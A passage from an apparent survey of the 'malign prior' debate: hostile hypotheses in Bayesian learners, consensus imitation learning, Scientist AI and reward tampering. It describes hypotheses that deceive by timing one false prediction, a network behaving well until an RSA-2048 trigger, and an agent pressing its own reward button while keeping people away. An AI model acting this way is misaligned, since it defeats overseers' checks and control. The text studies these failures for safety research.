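| 5 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.0002 |

The hostile hypothesis rises from 0.4% to 80% purely by predicting well. Its probability relative to the honest hypothesis stays the same, because Bayes' theorem compares the two only on past observations, which both predicted equally well. On the twenty-first morning, the robot calculates a 0.2 probability of ice, which is low enough for it to choose the bridge, and it drives onto the ice. The next update eliminates the hostile hypothesis, but only after the parcel has fallen into the river.

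If the honest program had been the one with the two-bit advantage, the robot would have calculated a probability of 0.8 and taken the road. The twenty mornings of evidence did not affect which program the robot considered more probable.

Xu argues that a hostile program need not be longer than an honest one, because nobody has to add an instruction such as "lie on the twenty-first morning" to an honest program. The hostile program specifies only a universe, and the beings in it decide for themselves when to lie.

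The bound on learning errors also doesn't prevent this. In the discussion of *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025), one commenter relied on this bound, and another replied that a hostile hypothesis can stay within it if its errors are strategically timed. Here the honest hypothesis has a prior of 0.001, so the bound allows total squared errors of ln(1000), or about 6.9, and the disastrous prediction contributes only 0.64.

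### Would an ideal agent have this problem?

Jessica Taylor (2017) asks in *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* why an agent would do better by consulting simulated beings. She imagines an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It can think about rockets, or it can simulate an alien civilisation and ask for a design. The aliens might supply a rocket that reaches Neptune but carries robots that serve the aliens' goals. The case is odd because the agent runs the simulation itself, so all the aliens' thinking takes place inside the agent.

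In Taylor's model, a rocket design is a string of bits. A design works if a hash function turns it into a string that begins with 100 zeros. Hash functions are easy to compute but very hard to reverse. A design is treacherous if its first bit is 1. Suppose the agent gets a utility of 2 from a working rocket, minus 1 if it is treacherous, while the simulated adviser gains only from a working treacherous rocket. The adviser knows two working designs, one loyal and one treacherous, but the agent knows neither.

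| What the agent does | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Guesses a design | About 10^−30 |
| Uses the adviser's treacherous design | 1 |
| Uses the loyal design | 2, but the agent does not know it |

The adviser sends the treacherous design. The agent computes its hash and confirms that the rocket will work. The agent can see the first bit, so the adviser has not deceived it, but it builds the rocket anyway because a payoff of 1 is still far better than almost nothing. Taylor assumes that both follow causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by what it causes. Refusing a useful design would not cause the adviser to have offered a better one, so the agent has no reason to refuse.

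If the agent knew what the adviser knows, it would pick the loyal design and ignore the message. Taylor concluded that the problem comes from this gap in knowledge, which would be strange in an ideal agent. An agent might avoid the gap by updating on every mathematical fact that any part of it computes, including its simulations. Logical inductors are algorithms that assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements by running a market of simulated traders. They do not fully avoid the gap, because some traders have information before the market as a whole does.

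In the comments, readers discussed how much computation closing the gap would take. One imagined an exact method that takes about 2^n steps and an opaque shortcut that takes about n² steps but has a small unknown bias. For n = 50, that is about 10^15 steps against 2,500. The agent may have good reason to trust the shortcut's general accuracy and still lack the computing power to find its bias. Another reader thought an agent could probably extract the hidden information, but only by giving up some efficiency.

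Taylor later accepted that an agent designed for maximum efficiency would probably contain hostile parts and devote some of its resources to a kind of immune system. Taylor compared such an agent to a whale, which can get cancer but has defences against it. A cancer that took over a whale could not feed itself and would need defences of its own. Taylor worried that the overhead could multiply if every part of an agent needed protection from its own parts. With ten nested levels that each add 10%, the total rises by a factor of about 2.6. One commenter thought this overhead would probably be manageable. Another doubted that a well-built mind would have the problem at all, because the human visual system never seems to attempt a takeover.

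### Why short descriptions do not exclude hostile hypotheses

A preference for short descriptions might keep the weight of hostile hypotheses low. A hostile hypothesis has to contain goals and planning as well as predict the world, so it seems that it should be longer than one that only predicts. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (Demski, 2021) replies that nobody knows how to prove this, and gives several reasons to doubt it.

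A hostile hypothesis may need no extra bits for goals and planning, because any hypothesis that predicts people already has to describe these, and a hostile one can reuse that description. A hypothesis that describes the wider world in detail may also already include the people who built the agent and how they test it, which is the information needed to time a deception.

It might also be possible to make any hypothesis hostile by adding a short piece of code. If the addition takes 20 bits, the hostile version starts with about a millionth of the original's weight. A real agent's list of hypotheses does not include the true one, so this low starting weight offers little reassurance. Hypotheses overtake one another as observations favour different ones, and 20 favourable observations can be enough to make up a million-to-one disadvantage.

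Demski's most general point is that a prior can predict very well and still be dangerous to base decisions on. A weather forecast that is wrong on one random day in a thousand is very useful, but if an adversary chooses the day, a fleet that relies on the forecast could be sunk. Even a sound preference for simplicity implies only that the true hypothesis is probably among the shorter ones, and a hostile hypothesis may be shorter than the true one.

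Penalising slow programs as well as long ones does not clearly help. The speed prior, for example, treats each doubling of running time like one extra bit of length. This penalty is mild, since even 10^120 steps add only about 400 bits, and it applies to a benign simulation of the universe too. A harsher penalty would rule out more kinds of calculation. But Demski points out that the human brain does a roughly constant amount of work for each thing it says or does, so any limit that allows useful long-running programs also allows some that are as clever as a person. A hostile program in a traffic control system could also spread a forbidden calculation over months of normal operation. Demski concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to tell whether penalising running time makes the problem better or worse.

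### Could the simulated beings do it?

The argument also assumes that the beings can work out which part of their universe to manipulate. Michael Cohen (2021), in *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, objected that they could not. The rule that copies part of their universe to the program's output has no effect inside that universe, so they cannot learn from observation which part it copies. In Cohen's example, there are 80 output instructions with three possibilities each, which leaves about 10^38 equally likely rules. The beings can infer only that their universe has predicted somebody's data well so far, which is a reason not to interfere.

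Christiano answered that the honest program has the same difficulty, since no simple rule reads out one particular camera on Earth either. Most of the 10^38 rules produce rubbish and drop out. Among the rest, Christiano thought that rules the beings could exploit had far more weight than rules that happen to read the camera, because a civilisation could write its message in many likely places at once, such as the highest-energy events in its universe. Even if the beings attempt this with a probability of only 1%, their program loses less than 7 bits. Cohen replied that a rational civilisation would not gamble in this way, and that each such assumption adds to the program's effective length, but neither of them could calculate the quantities in dispute.

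The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, pointed out that no computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior. The beings could influence that prior, but they live inside a program, so they cannot simulate anybody who uses it. They could simulate users of a practical substitute, but it would favour programs that answer quickly and give almost no weight to one that first had to simulate a universe for billions of years. To overcome this problem, the beings would have to understand the user well enough to manipulate them, using much less computation than the user's own method requires.

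One commenter thought such gaps were common. For example, if a government consults ten experts, one of them can guess how officials decide whom to trust without simulating the government. Another reader replied that the other nine can do the same. The first commenter also argued, contrary to Taylor's later view, that a predictor that used computation as efficiently as possible would be safe, because no hypothesis inside it could find a better method. They did not settle whether the beings' approximations would be good enough. One participant suspected that the scenario is too confused to have an answer, because it doesn't explain how anyone would come to use an uncomputable prior. Another thought the argument applied only to abstract designs in which programmers write every part by hand. Exact updating over all programs is such a design, whereas practical versions like MC-AIXI-CTW consider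 far fewer hypotheses.

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, showed that the manipulation does not need Solomonoff's prior. Matolcsi imagines an oracle, a system that only answers questions. Humans ask it whether, in ten years, their president will approve of going to war with a neighbouring alien civilisation or of giving in to its demands. War would in fact turn out better. But the oracle calculates that it is probably in a simulation, because simulations of such a moment take few resources to run, and that the simulators probably favour the aliens. It therefore predicts that the president will approve of giving in.

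Matolcsi thinks the main mistake is asking the oracle for probabilities instead of expected values. Suppose the oracle gives a probability of 0.99 to being in a simulation, where giving in will lead to approval, and 0.01 to being in the real world, where going to war will lead to approval. If the real decision matters 10,000 times as much, war is worth 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 and giving in is worth 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. An agent that applies the whole expected utility rule can therefore resist a manipulation that defeats a pure predictor.

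This defence works only if the agent's utility function gives simulations low stakes. AIXI's does not, because its utility is the reward it observes, and a simulated reward counts as much as a real one. An agent that is still learning what people want may not know which outcomes to treat as important, because simulators could also fake its evidence about human values.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, also thinks the problem extends beyond Solomonoff's prior. In a review of Xu's post, Kosoy traced it to hypotheses that are directly about the agent's own observations, which she calls "Cartesian". An agent with such hypotheses must explain why it sees the world through this camera and not from inside a star. "Somebody is simulating this camera's view in order to influence me" is a very simple explanation. On this view, any sufficiently powerful agent that favours simple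 explanations is at risk, including one based on neural networks. A reader suggested that an agent could decline to act whenever its motivations conflicted. Kosoy answered that an agent that paused at every tiny conflict would never get anything done. If its designers allowed some margin, she argued, the hostile hypotheses would dominate, because the agent would find them astronomically more likely. The reader replied that it was hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in any argument of this kind.

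Cole Wyeth, who had long rejected Christiano's argument, partly accepted it in 2025 for a similar reason. Solomonoff induction does not include the assumption that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts, and Wyeth came to see this as a mistake that somebody might exploit. But he also listed what the beings' universe would need: simple laws, life that evolves fairly early, inhabitants who care about influencing other universes, plenty of computing power, and perhaps a way to coordinate with rival simulators.

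Wyeth adds that the beings lose weight over time. The robot's hostile hypothesis lost none because its false prediction had a single fixed date. Suppose instead that 100 equally likely versions each make a false prediction at a different one of the next 100 important decisions. After 50 decisions, observations have ruled out half the versions, so together they have slowly lost only one bit of weight. But at the next decision, only one of the 50 remaining versions makes a false prediction, and the other 49 agree with the honest hypothesis. Simulators who spread their attempts over many decisions therefore have little influence over each one until few versions are left.

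Wyeth guessed that the prior is probably not malign in practice, and Matolcsi expected the issue not to matter in the medium term. *Malign Prior Arguments* (2026), an index of the debate on LessWrong, includes a 2022 post by Charlie Steiner, who accepts in the title that the prior is malign and adds, "It's not a big deal." The argument establishes that correct updating offers no protection against a hypothesis with enough prior weight and a well-timed false prediction, but not that any hypothesis in a buildable agent would have both.

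### A bad prior or an inner problem?

The robot on the twenty-first morning had the right utilities, updated exactly and chose the action with the highest expected utility, so it is unclear whether this was a failure of outer or inner alignment. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in the comments on *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* that the designers had specified the prior badly, and that this was an outer alignment failure.

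Wentworth argues that an objective has no meaning without a prior or data. When an agent maximises the expected value of U(X), X is a variable in the agent's model, and the prior helps determine what X refers to. Similarly, when training an image classifier, swapping "true" and "false" in the scoring formula produces exactly the same classifier as swapping them in the training labels, so there is no clear line between a bad objective and bad data.

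Wentworth's main example is Dr Nefarious, who wants to manipulate anybody who predicts his behaviour. He can influence an agent that predicts him correctly through what he chooses to do, and an agent that predicts him incorrectly has a false belief. A better search would not help, because nobody has specified what the agent should do in this situation. Wentworth thinks that once designers have specified everything properly, the only remaining way to fail is for some part of the system to exploit weaknesses in an imperfect search so that the search misses the best option. Wentworth would reserve the term "inner alignment" for that failure.

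Demski replied that this applies only to optimisation in which the system has everything it needs to score its options. In optimisation under uncertainty, some of that information is missing. Developers who train a network want it to be accurate on data that do not exist yet. They use old data as a substitute, add a penalty for complexity, and often stop training while the score is still improving, which would make no sense if the score were what they wanted. The search therefore can't be called imperfect, because there is no complete objective to judge it against. Demski placed the inner problem in how the system fills in the missing information, which involves the prior and the search together, and described this as an updated version of the distinction between selection and control.

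Wentworth pointed out that a prior turns the uncertain problem into a well-defined one. Demski agreed, but replied that the problem is then how to choose a prior without hostile hypotheses, whatever people call it, and that one failure can be both an outer and an inner alignment failure. Wentworth thought the outer label was more useful, because the designers have to fix the outer part in any case.

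They came closest to agreeing on a different division, between what a utility function refers to and how the agent handles uncertainty. Hostile hypotheses would belong to the uncertainty side. Wentworth found this plausible but doubted that "optimisation under uncertainty" was the right description of it, and neither had a formal version. Demski also separated ordinary faults in handling uncertainty, such as learning too slowly, from the fault that hostile hypotheses exploit. Statisticians can study ordinary faults through average errors and long-run frequencies, but these measures can miss a hostile hypothesis, which needs only one well-timed error. In the robot example, no measure of average error would have distinguished the hostile hypothesis from the honest one during the first twenty mornings.

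## Can a Bayesian learner be protected against such hypotheses?

Designers can make a Bayesian agent act only where all its plausible hypotheses agree and ask a person where they disagree, instead of letting it follow its most probable hypothesis. If at least one plausible hypothesis is honest, a hostile one can make the agent ask a question but cannot determine its action. Demski calls this method the consensus algorithm in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*.

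*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proved bounds for a version in which the learner imitates a person. The bounds hold only if the learner's hypotheses include a correct model of that person, and they are too loose to rule out any realistic disaster. Yoshua Bengio has proposed a Bayesian predictor that checks the actions of other systems. A neural network would approximate the predictor's Bayesian updating, so the predictor's safety depends on further assumptions that nobody has tested.

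### Acting where the models agree

The learner's hypotheses are models of the demonstrator, the person it imitates. Each model gives a probability to every action in every situation. The learner has no utilities, so it uses only the updating half of the standard rule. At each step it does the following:

1. Update the weight of every model by Bayes' theorem, using only actions that the demonstrator chose.
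2. Rank the models by weight and shortlist each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it. The designers choose α, which is a small number.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any model on the shortlist gives it.
4. Pick an action with those probabilities. If they add up to less than one, use the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator to choose.

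Suppose the shortlist contains two models:

| | Action a | Action b | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | – |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| Learner | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

If Model 1 is correct, the demonstrator chooses action a 70% of the time when asked. Action a then has a total probability of 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.64, and action b has 0.36, which is 1.2 times its probability if the demonstrator always chose. More generally, while the correct model is on the shortlist, the learner's own probability for an action cannot exceed the demonstrator's. If the learner asks with probability θ, the total probability of any action is therefore at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's, so an action that the demonstrator would never take has a probability of zero.

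The same method would have saved the bridge robot on the twenty-first morning. Suppose its hypotheses predict what an experienced driver would do. After twenty of the driver's choices, the honest hypothesis has a weight of 0.20 and the hostile one has 0.80. The hostile hypothesis now predicts that the driver will cross the bridge, and the honest one predicts that the driver will take the road. The lowest probability that either hypothesis gives each action is therefore zero, so the robot asks the driver. The driver takes the road, and the update eliminates the hostile hypothesis.

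This works only if α is small enough. The honest hypothesis started with a weight of 0.001, the hostile one with 0.004 and the coin toss with 0.995. An α of 0.0001 puts all three on the shortlist, but an α of 0.01 leaves only the coin toss. Its probabilities add up to one, so the robot never asks, learns nothing and always picks its route at random.

### What the theorems guarantee

Earlier proofs about imitation assumed that the environment restarts. Cohen and colleagues dropped this assumption, so in their setting one mistake can affect everything that follows. They assume that the learner's list of models includes the correct model of the demonstrator, with a prior weight of w. The list can be infinite and could include, for example, every program whose running time grows in proportion to the length of its input.

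They prove that the correct model stays on the shortlist for ever with probability at least 1 − α/w. Under Bayesian updating, the inverse of the correct model's weight starts at 1/w and never rises on average, so the chance that it ever exceeds 1/α is at most α/w.

Questions also become rarer. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ |A| × (24/w + 12) ÷ α³

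where E stands for the average over everything that might happen. Because the sum is finite, θ has to shrink towards zero, although the learner may never stop asking altogether. Over the first t steps, the expected number of questions grows no faster than t^(2/3). If a run is a thousand times longer, the limit on the share of steps with a question is ten times lower.

The main result concerns any bad event within the first t steps. Let p be its probability if the demonstrator had chosen every action, and let s be the right-hand side of the formula above. The probability that the event happens under the learner while the correct model stays on the shortlist is at most

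t²s ÷ [log(t²s ÷ 27p) − 3 log log(1 + t^(2/3) s^(1/3) ÷ 3p^(1/3))]³

This result also requires that an action has the same effects whoever chose it. The bound goes to zero as p does, but very slowly, because p appears only inside logarithms.

The numbers show how slowly. Take two actions and a correct model with a generous prior weight of 1%:

| α | Chance that the correct model ever leaves the shortlist | Limit on the sum of θ³ |
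|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | At most 10% | 5 × 10^12 |
| 0.0001 | At most 1% | 5 × 10^15 |
| 0.00001 | At most 0.1% | 5 × 10^18 |

With an α of 0.0001, the theorem allows the learner to ask a question at every step for about the first 5 × 10^15 steps. The main result keeps the probability of a disaster below 1% over a thousand steps only if the demonstrator's own probability of causing it is below about 10^(−34,000,000). The theorems show that finite limits exist without restarts, but the limits are far too loose for a safety case.

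The algorithm does much better than its bounds in a simulation by Cohen and colleagues. The demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients by choosing four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3^12 = 531,441 possible models. Clients quit if the recommendations clearly don't follow their preferred pattern. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the learner asked the demonstrator about 487 questions on average, and no client quit. Three eighths of the steps require a recommendation, and the learner asked for help in about 4% of those. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's limit on the sum of θ³ is about 2 × 10^50. But the simulation is an easy case, because the list includes the correct model by design and none of the other models makes predictions designed to mislead.

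### How many questions hostile hypotheses can force

Michael Cohen presented the result to safety researchers in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). Christiano answered with a case in which the learner has to ask many questions. Suppose there are 1,000 models, one correct and 999 bad, and 1,000 dangerous decisions. On 999 of the decisions, a single bad model disagrees with all the others and is wrong. On the remaining decision, all the bad models agree on a catastrophic action and only the correct model disagrees.

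The learner sees one model disagree with 999 others each time and cannot tell which kind of decision it is facing, so it always has to ask. Cohen pointed out that the answers eliminate some models, but accepted the conclusion. The number of questions can therefore grow in proportion to 1/w, whereas the bound on the errors of ordinary Bayesian prediction grows only with ln(1/w), which here is about 7 instead of 1,000. Christiano thought that a correct model of a person would probably have a prior weight below 2^(−10^14), at which the learner could need to ask more questions than anyone could answer.

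Vanessa Kosoy replied with an algorithm in which the number of questions the learner asks depends mainly on how much prior weight hostile hypotheses have compared with the correct one. In its simplest form, there are two actions, and every hypothesis predicts one of them with certainty. The designers know that the correct hypothesis has a weight of at least δ and that all the hostile ones together have at most ε. The learner discards every hypothesis with a weight below δ, then adds up the weight behind each action. If one action leads by more than ε, hostile hypotheses cannot have decided the result, so the learner takes that action. It also acts if all the remaining hypotheses agree, and otherwise it asks a question.

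While the total remaining weight is much larger than ε, the learner asks only when the two sides are almost equal, so each answer removes about half the weight. After that, each answer removes at least one hypothesis, and only about ε/δ of them can remain. The learner therefore asks roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions in total. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.00001, that is about 10 + 100 questions, compared with 100,000 for 1/δ.

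Christiano agreed that this answered the objection for people who act predictably. For people whose choices are partly random, he expected the number to grow with the square of ε/δ. He also thought there was a significant probability that ε/δ was at least 2^100 (about 10^30). He argued that if a full model of a person takes a trillion bits, it would not be surprising for the honest version to be 100 bits longer than a hostile one.

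Cohen guessed that the honest version would be shorter because it would not have to decide when to mislead. Christiano replied that removing part of a program does not always leave a shorter one, since a short program can generate a long one and then run it. The consensus algorithm does not settle this dispute, but with a small enough α, a bad ratio leads to too many questions instead of a disaster.

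Cohen also expected many hostile models to attack at the same moments, because some decisions matter far more than others. One answer to the learner's question would then eliminate all of them. Christiano objected that a competent hostile model would avoid moments when the learner was likely to ask. Cohen replied that a hostile model has no safe moment to attack, because the learner asks when the models disagree. Any false prediction therefore causes a question, as long as the correct model is on the shortlist.

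Koen Holtman, another commenter, worked out what happens when α is too large. In his example, 10^10 models have equal weight, and all but one plan the same attack at the same moment. If α is 0.0001, the shortlist has room for only 10,000 models. The correct model is almost certainly not among them, so the learner carries out the attack without asking. If α is below 10^(−10), every model is on the shortlist and the learner asks. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees nothing when α is larger than w. But the designers do not know w, and Cohen and colleagues say they can offer no general guidance on estimating it.

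### When no model is correct

The proofs require a model that matches the demonstrator's probabilities exactly, which no practical model of a person does. Cohen and colleagues call this one of the main weaknesses of their results. They hope that if the best available model rarely causes certain bad events, the learner will rarely cause them too.

Demski doubts that an honest model would stay on the shortlist under these conditions. Suppose the learner is imitating Sally, and each of its models is right about her in a different way by luck. An honest model correctly predicts how she feels about flowers, and a hostile one how she feels about butter. If butter unexpectedly becomes important in Sally's life, the honest model makes a run of bad predictions and drops off the shortlist. If this happens to every honest model, the remaining models can agree on something harmful. When no model is correct,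 two models can keep overtaking each other forever, so no fixed α guarantees that an honest one stays on the shortlist.

Cohen replied that there should also be an honest model that contains knowledge about butter, and that a capable learner could combine the knowledge in two models into a new one. The outcome would then still depend on the relative weight of honest and hostile models. This is plausible for a learner that searches through every reasonable model, but Cohen acknowledged that a learner with a more efficient way of generating hypotheses might miss that honest model.

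A request for help could come when the person is unprepared, for example while a driver is drinking coffee. Cohen suggested warning the driver a few steps ahead. Demski's larger worry was that hostile hypotheses can influence people by controlling when the learner asks for help. Cohen argued that a hostile model can do this only once, because its false prediction eliminates it. The timing of one question among a million possible steps carries about 20 bits of information, and Cohen doubted that this was enough to cause a catastrophe.

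Agreement between predictions also cannot protect against every harmful hypothesis. Kosoy pointed out that a hypothesis that makes no false predictions might still do harm through the physical side effects of running it.

### Replacing the list with neural networks

An exact Bayesian learner keeps every hypothesis and its weight. Gradient descent normally keeps only one network, so there are no other hypotheses to consult. Designers could train a hundred networks from different random starting points and require them to agree, but this takes about a hundred times as much computation. Mikulik warned that the networks might share the same errors, because they come from the same kind of training. Cohen agreed and said he claimed to have solved the problem only for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

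Hubinger at first objected that the paper avoided the problem by assuming that the trained model is a perfect Bayesian. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, explained that Bayesian updating represents the training process, which selects among models that may be hostile. Hubinger then withdrew the objection and became more enthusiastic about the work, but still thought that most of the danger comes from the ways gradient descent differs from Bayesian updating.

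Kosoy proposed training a network to ask for help by itself. It would practise in a huge variety of artificial worlds, with a small reward for an accurate prediction, no reward for asking, and a penalty for giving some outcome too high a probability. If the real world resembled a random draw from the same collection, a network that almost never made mistakes in training would be unlikely to make one in use. Hubinger answered that a capable network would notice the difference between training and use. For example, it could behave well until it saw evidence that somebody had factored the very large number RSA-2048, which its trainers could not test because they could not factor the number themselves. Kosoy considered this a failure of the assumption that the real world is in the collection, but whatever the cause, the theorem does not cover such a network.

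### Imitation and its ceiling

An imitator is about as safe as the person it copies, but only about as capable. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Adam Shimi argued that if some other method produces superhuman AI, developers will have a strong incentive to abandon imitation.

One way around this ceiling is to imitate a person who can consult many copies of an earlier imitator, and then repeat the process with the improved version. Shimi worried that errors would accumulate over successive rounds. Kosoy thought that a more cautious α could keep them within limits, using somewhat more resources. Cohen expected the bounds to carry over from round to round but to grow. Charlie Steiner doubted that people were a good enough starting point, because they have poor safety properties.

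In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter defend the more modest claim that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. They answer six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve a subroutine inside the learner. Their claim is compatible with Shimi's objection, because an imitator could be quite safe and still do nothing to stop someone else from building a more capable and more dangerous system.

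### Checking actions for harm

The shortlist can also be used to check an agent that is not an imitator. Each hypothesis gives a probability that a proposed action will cause a specified harm. If the correct hypothesis is on the shortlist, the true probability of harm cannot exceed the highest of these estimates. Bengio, Cohen and others proposed bounds of this kind in 2024 for a Bayesian predictor that approves or blocks an agent's actions.

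Suppose three hypotheses have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and put the probability that an action causes harm at 1%, 2% and 15%. The weighted average is 2.7%, so a check that blocks anything above 5% would allow the action. If the check used the highest estimate instead, it would block the action. Hostile hypotheses could then stop the agent from acting but could not get a dangerous action approved.

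This caution can also lock in a mistake, much as a dogmatic prior does. If a hypothesis wrongly predicts disaster on the bridge, the check keeps the robot from gathering evidence against that hypothesis. The imitation learner avoids this problem because the demonstrator provides an answer when there is a disagreement. A check that only blocks actions needs another source of evidence.

### Scientist AI

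In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would form theories about the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. *AI and World Models* (2026) describes the system's two main parts as a world model and an inference engine, and says that Bengio's short-term plans use neural networks for both. It also suggests that ordinary software could verify the networks' Bayesian inferences, as it verifies proofs. Software can check how well two given hypotheses predicted the data, but it can't fully check a hypothesis's final probability, which also depends on all its rivals, including any the network failed to propose.

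The most developed version comes from LawZero, a research organisation that Bengio founded. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a network that estimates the probability of any statement y given a context x. Its target is the exact Bayesian answer

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

where P₀ is the prior and Dₙ is a fixed set of n observations. The system has three stages:

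1. Rewrite the training data so that claims are separate from facts. A sentence from the Flat Earth Society becomes a record that the society made this claim, and whether the claim is true is left for the network to estimate.
2. Train the network towards Pₙ. A second learned component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved facts that could account for the data, and the network estimates how likely each one is.
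3. Put ordinary code around the network. Before releasing an answer, the code has the network estimate how much this would raise the risk of harm compared with staying silent. If the increase is above a threshold, the code withholds the answer.

Rewriting the data is meant to stop the network from adopting goals described in the text. A language model that learns to continue human text also learns to continue text that expresses a wish to survive. The rewritten data presents such text only as evidence that somebody wrote it.

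| Part | In the theory | In a working system |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian updating | Exact, but far too expensive to compute | A network approximates the result |
| Separating claims from facts | Every record has the right label | Automated, with occasional errors; no complete algorithm yet |
| Unobserved explanations | Average over all of them | The Explainer proposes a small sample |
| Comparing risk with the threshold | Exact | Exact code, using the network's estimate of the risk |

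In the imitation learner, ordinary code does the updating, makes the shortlist and determines whether to ask. Here, code carries out only the last comparison exactly.

### Predictions that make themselves true

A predictor can influence the world through its answers. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. Any probability between 1/4 and 3/4 that the predictor announces for a step to the right becomes the true probability. Every forecast in that range is accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the predictor gives. The predictor could steer the marker to position 10, while keeping every forecast accurate, by favouring a step right when the marker is to the left of 10 and a step left when it is to the right.

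Their remedy is to keep the consequences of the network's answers out of training. Developers must not base rewards, or the choice between versions of the network, on what happened after someone used its answers. Bengio and colleagues formalise this as a symmetry. If two futures are equally probable under the prior and differ only in which outcome occurs, swapping them must not change how training proceeds. A predictor with the same symmetry cannot steer the marker to 10, because it would have to pull equally towards −10. It could still steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image. They acknowledge this exception, and they acknowledge that the symmetry is hard to check by observing a network's behaviour.

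### Do the guarantees survive the approximation?

The accuracy results hold only in the limit of unlimited computation. Bengio and colleagues assume that the network's answers converge to Pₙ on nearly all the questions it will receive. From this they prove that the network will rarely be very confident when Pₙ is not. After any finite amount of training, the network may still be badly overconfident on some questions. One such error at the wrong moment could be enough to cause harm, as on the robot's twenty-first morning.

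A separate theorem is intended to cover this case. It groups all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss and states that

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies the share by at most 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If training can multiply the share by a billion, the bound is 1, which provides no guarantee.

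The theorem allows for an imperfect network, but nobody has measured C or R. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm usually requires many coordinated underestimates of risk, which are unlikely to arise by chance. They expect C to be small because training never rewards harmful consequences. Both arguments are reasonable for predictors with random errors but weaker in the bands with the lowest loss, where every predictor is good and R depends on how many good predictors are dangerous. This is close to the ratio of hostile to honest hypotheses that Christiano and Kosoy could not estimate.

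The theorem also measures danger as a departure from the exact Bayesian answer, so it doesn't cover a hostile hypothesis with enough weight in Pₙ itself. A perfect network would reproduce that hypothesis's false predictions with zero loss. Bengio and colleagues assume that Pₙ is safe enough once the risk check is in place. They suggest that under a broad prior, the mechanisms needed for a complicated harmful plan should have little weight. Christiano's argument about hostile hypotheses contradicts this suggestion.

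In the bridge robot example, the outcome depends on the kind of check. Suppose the hostile program is ten bits shorter than the honest one, and both have predicted correctly for so long that no other hypothesis matters. The honest hypothesis then has a weight of about 0.001, so on the morning when the two disagree, the exact Bayesian probability of ice is about 0.1%. A check that blocks risks above 5% lets the robot cross. The consensus algorithm with an α of 0.0001 still has the honest hypothesis on its shortlist, so the robot asks the driver. Scientist AI checks risk with a single probability averaged over hypotheses, which can hide the disagreement that would have prompted a question.

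*AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the predictor with other controls that are at least partly independent of it. For example, when an AI agent proposes a software patch, the predictor estimates the consequences, and separate checks can still stop the patch if that estimate is wrong. This approach can help even if the prior contains hostile hypotheses, but only if the other checks do not rely on the same mistaken prediction.

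## Does an agent that maximises expected utility pursue the goal its designers intended?

Michael Cohen argued in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that a perfect planner adds no goal of its own. He divided intelligent agency into prediction and planning. Ideal planning is expectimax, and Cohen could not see how anything inside that calculation could produce a plan other than the one the predictions favour. He concluded that inner alignment is a problem of prediction, where hostile hypotheses can gain influence, and that researchers should test their solutions on prediction.

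Steven Byrnes had made a similar point in a 2020 forum comment about AlphaGo. DeepMind's programmers wrote its tree search by hand, so he thought there was no risk of the search working towards any goal except the one they had coded.

The bridge robot fits this description. Its goal consists of three numbers in its code, and its planner only compares averages of those numbers. If it takes the wrong route, the fault lies in the probabilities or the utilities, and a programmer can read both.

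However, Cohen's argument applies to a planner that follows every branch to the end of the task. AlphaGo's search stops early and relies on a learned value function, so part of what it maximises comes from training. The argument also does not show that the coded goal is the right one. Suppose customers press a green button on a delivery robot when a parcel arrives intact, and each press gives a reward of 1. A perfect planner that uses this reward as its utility will maximise presses. If it finds that it can press the button with its own arm, it will do so and have a reason to keep people away from the button.

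Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) write in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that, under several assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises expected utility would probably recognise an incentive to escape oversight and take control of its own reward. It would then be maximising its reward without doing what its designers wanted.

### A goal that programmers cannot write down yet

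The programmers could avoid the button problem by putting the intended goal directly into the code. This was possible for the bridge robot because they also wrote its list of outcomes. A more general agent learns its world model from data, and that model does not exist yet when the programmers write the utility function. Byrnes gives the example of an agent meant to make paperclips. Its source code contains no concept of a paperclip for the utility function to refer to. The concept forms later, as a pattern among a huge number of unlabelled weights.

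Designers therefore usually supply rewards and let the agent learn a value function from them. Reward differs from value. If a robot is rewarded for being high up, a spot near the top of a slide brings a high reward now but has a low value, because the robot will soon be at the bottom. The correct value function satisfies the Bellman equation, which is Hutter's expectimax recursion with the current situation in place of the whole history.

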